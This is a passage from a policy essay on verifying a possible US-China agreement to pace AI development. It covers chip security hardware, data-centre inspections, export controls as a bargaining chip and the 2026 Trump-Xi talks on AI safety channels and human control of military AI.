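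An earlier agreement would have to use what already exists, such as cloud companies' billing records, power meters, location checks and human inspectors. Ansari's analysis suggests that regulators could first adapt the performance counters already in AI chips, which are good enough when companies cooperate, and then move to sealed guarantee processors for rivals who might cheat.

There is much less evidence on cost. Location signals are cheap, as CSET found, but location is the easiest thing to check. Aarne and Petrie suggest that giving every chip two sets of security hardware, one from each side, might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, which they think buyers could bear. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they exclude inspectors, supervised factories and any loss of computing speed.

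### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Verification is useful only to governments that might want to slow down. In 2026, people close to the industry began asking for ways to do that. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools to pace AI development, which is roughly what verification researchers are trying to build.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, which explains why American companies feel constrained. That limit applies when the rival keeps advancing. If China verifiably slowed down too, American developers could slow down without using up their lead. The essay's advice to keep the lead as large as possible therefore makes most sense if a verified agreement isn't achievable.

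Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the U.S. and Chinese governments had just held their first AI dialogue, although President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

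At their Washington summit that month, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump made clear that he wouldn't slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States led by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". The model predicts this behavior from a confident leader, because verification requires openness and a government that expects to win has little reason to open up.

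Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Shared tests would be useful because two countries can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability unless they measure it the same way. The incident channel was less developed. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

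After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said in Washington that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. He gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Counting chips wouldn't help much, because the number of chips an army has doesn't show whether a person approved an attack.

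Xi's public position leaves some room for a deal. He called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But neither government has announced a commitment to limit training, declare data centres or admit inspectors. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would surely include an international inspectorate.

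The political premise now has some support, though it is weak. Both leaders say publicly that AI needs joint safeguards, which neither the research nor the talks had visibly achieved a year earlier. There is no sign that compute governance research led them to this position, and no sign yet that they want the tools it offers.

### Whether chip controls help or hinder a deal

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. China wants controls like these lifted, and some people think the United States could offer to relax them in return for limits on training and access for inspectors.

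Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls are a poor bargaining asset because chips are no longer a lasting choke point. Smugglers evade the controls, and better algorithms let developers such as DeepSeek do more with less hardware. Countries also gain from spreading AI through their economies, which doesn't always require the best chips. The paper still recommends compute governance, with several layers of control that include thresholds for training compute and checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud.

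The best reply is that chip controls don't have to last to be useful in a negotiation. If they will matter less each year, the United States should offer to trade them soon, while China still wants them lifted. Better algorithms don't rule out a deal either. Aarne and Petrie expect the developers with the most chips to stay ahead, and if they do, an agreement that covers large clusters would still cover the most capable AI.

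How much China would mind losing access depends on what the United States offers. Bessent said after the summit that China was ordering few H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, so permission to buy more may not be worth much. Rented computing power looks like a better offer because Chinese developers depend on it for training, the United States could withdraw it if China broke the agreement, and the chips are in third countries that might admit inspectors. Chipmaking machines would be worth more to China, but the United States couldn't get them back.

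The US government hasn't used the controls this way. When it approved H200 sales, it asked for a share of the revenue but no verification. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. KJZZ's account mentions no safety condition that China could meet to get more. Congress may also take the option away by passing a law, such as the AI Overwatch Act, that forbids the sales a president would offer in a trade.

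Controls also change how much each side wants an agreement. Suppose they raise America's chance of winning a race from 70% to 80%. With the values used in the table, the value of racing to China falls from 0.41 to 0.27, which strengthens its existing preference for an agreement. But the value of racing to the United States rises from 0.95 to 1.08, so it no longer wants to sign.

Critics of American export controls fear that they also make an agreement harder to verify. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could deliberately divide up the chip supply chain so that no bloc could leave an agreement and secretly make advanced chips alone. The controls instead give China a reason to build a complete domestic supply chain, which would leave inspectors with more factories to check and make it easier for China to leave an agreement. But China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, so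 they have at most strengthened this effort.

Smuggling creates a more immediate problem, because a chip census requires China to declare all its chips, including smuggled ones. Chinese companies would be reluctant to list chips that could lead to sanctions or expose their suppliers. Washington would have to offer an amnesty for the declared chips, which will be harder to defend in Congress as its enforcement becomes stricter.

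Chip controls could therefore support an agreement, but only if American leaders decided what they wanted in exchange and kept the power to deliver it. Washington's current use of the controls probably makes an agreement slightly less likely. A Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China might accept a channel for communicating about incidents on those terms, but it is unlikely to open its data centres to inspection.

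### Whether both sides could accept tools built for export enforcement

Most political support for checking chips currently comes from people who want to stop smuggling. If location checks and signed reports spread for that reason, a later treaty could use them without waiting years for new hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect any international body's first standard to be improvised from existing technology.

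Security features in commercial chips would probably not be good enough for long. Companies design them to stop ordinary thieves and hackers, not a foreign government with unlimited access to the chip, and they rush the work because their competitors do. A function that catches a dishonest reseller may be useless against the Chinese or American state.

Distrust is at least as large an obstacle. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Beijing has already voiced similar fears about NVIDIA's H20 chip. NVIDIA's monitoring service now lets the Commerce Department audit some foreign customers, and Chinese officials would have good reason to see that service as an American intelligence tool, even if a treaty renamed it.

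Export-enforcement tools also monitor only one side. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, so it would give Beijing no information about American data centres. A mutual agreement would require Chinese inspectors to have access to OpenAI's and Google's clusters, and Huawei's chips to have the same functions as NVIDIA's. American companies that accept tracking of their exports might fight hard against foreign inspection at home.

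Some parts could be reused more easily than others. Anyone can examine the software for a location check, and each country could run its own servers to time the replies. Aarne and Petrie think experts could also verify an existing design for the guarantee processor's circuits and firmware. The tamper-proof enclosure is harder to reuse because there is no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier is sound. Aarne and Petrie think rivals may have to design a new one together.

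Countries that can't work together closely could each make one of two security processors for a device. Every instruction would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had it too. Alternatively, each country could build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the enclosures strong.

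An agreement could begin with the United States and China each declaring a few large data centres and letting the other count the chips and install cameras that show the hardware but not the computations. This would require no new chips and no American software in Chinese machines, and it would test whether either government is willing to let the other inspect its data centres.
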